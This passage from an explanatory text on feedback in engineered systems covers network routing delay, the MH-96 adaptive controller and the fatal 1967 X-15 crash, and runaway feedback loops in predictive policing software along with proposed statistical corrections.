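|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Links per path | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Links on the shortest possible path | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by almost half although traffic rose by 13 per cent. Part of the improvement had another cause, because the shortest possible paths were 18 per cent shorter in the August sample. Delay per link still fell by 29 per cent, but shorter paths also reduce queues, since each packet uses fewer links. The total load on the links, calculated as traffic multiplied by the number of links each packet used, fell by about 15 per cent.

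The comparison therefore does not show exactly how much of the improvement came from damping the oscillations, but other evidence supports a large effect. Packet losses from congestion fell sharply after the installation, even though traffic kept growing. The engineers had also changed only the costs used by the method for computing routes, not the method itself.

### A controller that looked for its own stability limit

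The X-15 rocket plane flew as high as 354,200 feet (108 kilometres). Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at that height but a strong effect lower down, so a controller gain suited to one altitude could be far too low or too high at another. Other supersonic aircraft usually adjusted their gains using measurements of the surrounding air. The MH-96, an adaptive controller that Minneapolis-Honeywell built for one of the three X-15s, instead searched for the highest usable gain during flight.

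Gregory's *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar* describes a controller that slowly raises its gain until the hydraulic servo, which helps to move the control surfaces, enters a small limit cycle. A filter picks out motion near the expected frequency, and the controller compares the size of that motion with a fixed reference. It lowers the gain if the motion is larger than the reference and raises the gain if the motion is smaller. In tests on an F-101 fighter, the servo oscillated four times per second, and the pilots could not detect the oscillation.

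This method avoids the shortage of informative data that affects other adaptive controllers, because the oscillation acts as a permanent test signal. But it works only if the oscillation accurately indicates how close the loop is to instability. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the gain could end up too low or too high when this condition failed. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's commands could move the servo and make the controller lower its gain unnecessarily. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation, so the gain rose past the stability limit until a disturbance took up the slack and the controls began to shake.

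A large command could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The servo loop then became unstable, and its oscillations grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch controller was using all their available movement.

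Delay made the loop more prone to oscillate. The tail could vibrate at its own natural frequency, so engineers added a filter to keep the controller from exciting that vibration. The filter delayed the signal and caused new limit cycles, so the engineers had to accept weaker filtering and lower the whole range of permitted gains. The control surfaces also had a speed limit, which added more delay whenever the servo commanded faster movement. Filter delay and speed limits could cause oscillations even without adaptation, when the gain was fixed at a high value.

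The MH-96 nevertheless performed well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft, and it damped oscillations especially well during reentry.

#### The flight of 15 November 1967

The last of these flights killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the following sequence:

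| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in an onboard experiment begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
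| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

During the final limit cycle, the tail surfaces swung to the ends of their travel at full speed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that these swings produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The instability did not cause the spin, which began 36 seconds earlier.

Researchers disagree about how much the adaptive system contributed to the earlier events. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a model of the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, entered a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the same flight despite the same fault.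 They concluded that the MH-96's gains, although adaptive, could not compensate for the change in the aircraft.

The 80 per cent loss is an assumption. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data and took the sequence of events from the radio transcript. Their simulated aircraft never left the spin, but the real one did before the limit cycle began. Their model limits how far the tail surfaces could move but not how fast, and the speed limit was important in the earlier incidents. The simulation shows that such a fault could lead to a similar crash, but not that it caused this one. The modern controller differs from the MH-96 in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adapting the gain.

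*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) draws on reconstructed flight data and simulation, and emphasises how electrical, control and instrument failures together affected the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. In a related account, Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and left Adams without reliable control while it lasted. The contributing factors they list include the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain and a display that used one instrument in two different modes. They also fault ground controllers for not aborting the flight despite clear signs of malfunction.

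The evidence that closed-loop instability destroyed the aircraft is strong, but it is less clear that adaptation was essential. A fixed gain of the same size might have produced the same oscillation, given the filter delay and how slowly the control surfaces could move. The adaptive rule matters because it chose the gain and because misleading signals could prevent it from lowering the gain in time. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the limit cycle by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

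*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA did not abandon the approach, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the control system planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrowed concepts from the X-15.

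### Patrols that follow their own records

Some police departments use software to predict where crimes will occur, then send patrols there. The crimes that officers find enter the data for the next prediction. The patrols can therefore change which crimes the police record even if the crime rate stays the same. This differs from performative prediction, in which a model changes the outcomes themselves.

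*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the neighbourhood. Each day, one officer draws a ball to decide where to patrol and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, rather than at half. For example, in the data that Ensign and colleagues used, two areas of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Even if crime were equally common in both from then on, the area with more records would keep receiving about 62 per cent of the patrols.

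If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually receives every patrol. Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on each visit to area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B. Each area's records grow in proportion to both its crime rate and the number of records it already has, so the proportional growth rate of B's records is 10 per cent higher than that of A's. B's correct share of patrols would be 52 per cent, but its actual share approaches 100 per cent.

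The theorem does not cover how fast this happens. If both areas start with 100 records, B on average has twice as many as A only after A has about 100,000. With one patrol a day, that would take nearly 8,000 years. At these rates, the bias in the starting records would matter much more in practice than the eventual runaway.

The runaway was much faster in a simulation of the two Oakland areas. Ensign and colleagues used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day and removed each old record with 1 per cent probability per round. The area with more crime should have received 57 per cent of the patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

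Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the patrols no longer all went to one area, but a modest, permanent bias remained in how they were divided. Their formula gives the busier area about 60 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 57. If the second area is replaced with a quieter one, the busier area gets 66 per cent instead of 61.

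#### Correcting for where the officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose ignoring some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one of two areas, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other area. Frequent visits then no longer give an area more weight, and the ratio of recorded crimes in the two areas approaches the true ratio of their crime rates. This can waste a lot of data, including 82 per cent of the discoveries if crime is equally common in both areas. A related method keeps every record but gives less weight to crimes from heavily patrolled areas.

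In 300 simulated one-year runs, an implementation of PredPol, a commercial prediction system, retrained every day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the correction, the shares of patrols varied widely between runs and did not approach the true ratio. With the correction, the shares fluctuated around the true ratio, though the predictions remained noisy. The correction only filters the incoming data, so a police department could use it without changing the software.

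These results establish a possible mechanism but do not measure it in a real police department. The starting records came from Oakland, but the later crimes were simulated from estimates of drug use. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true crime rate. They acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, so their correction might not work.

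The simulation also chose patrol locations at random, with probabilities matching the predicted crime rates, whereas departments usually send officers to the areas with the highest predictions. The departments' rule could strengthen the feedback, because a small difference in the records could redirect every patrol. To measure the loop in a real city, a department could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas and compare what they find with the forecasts.
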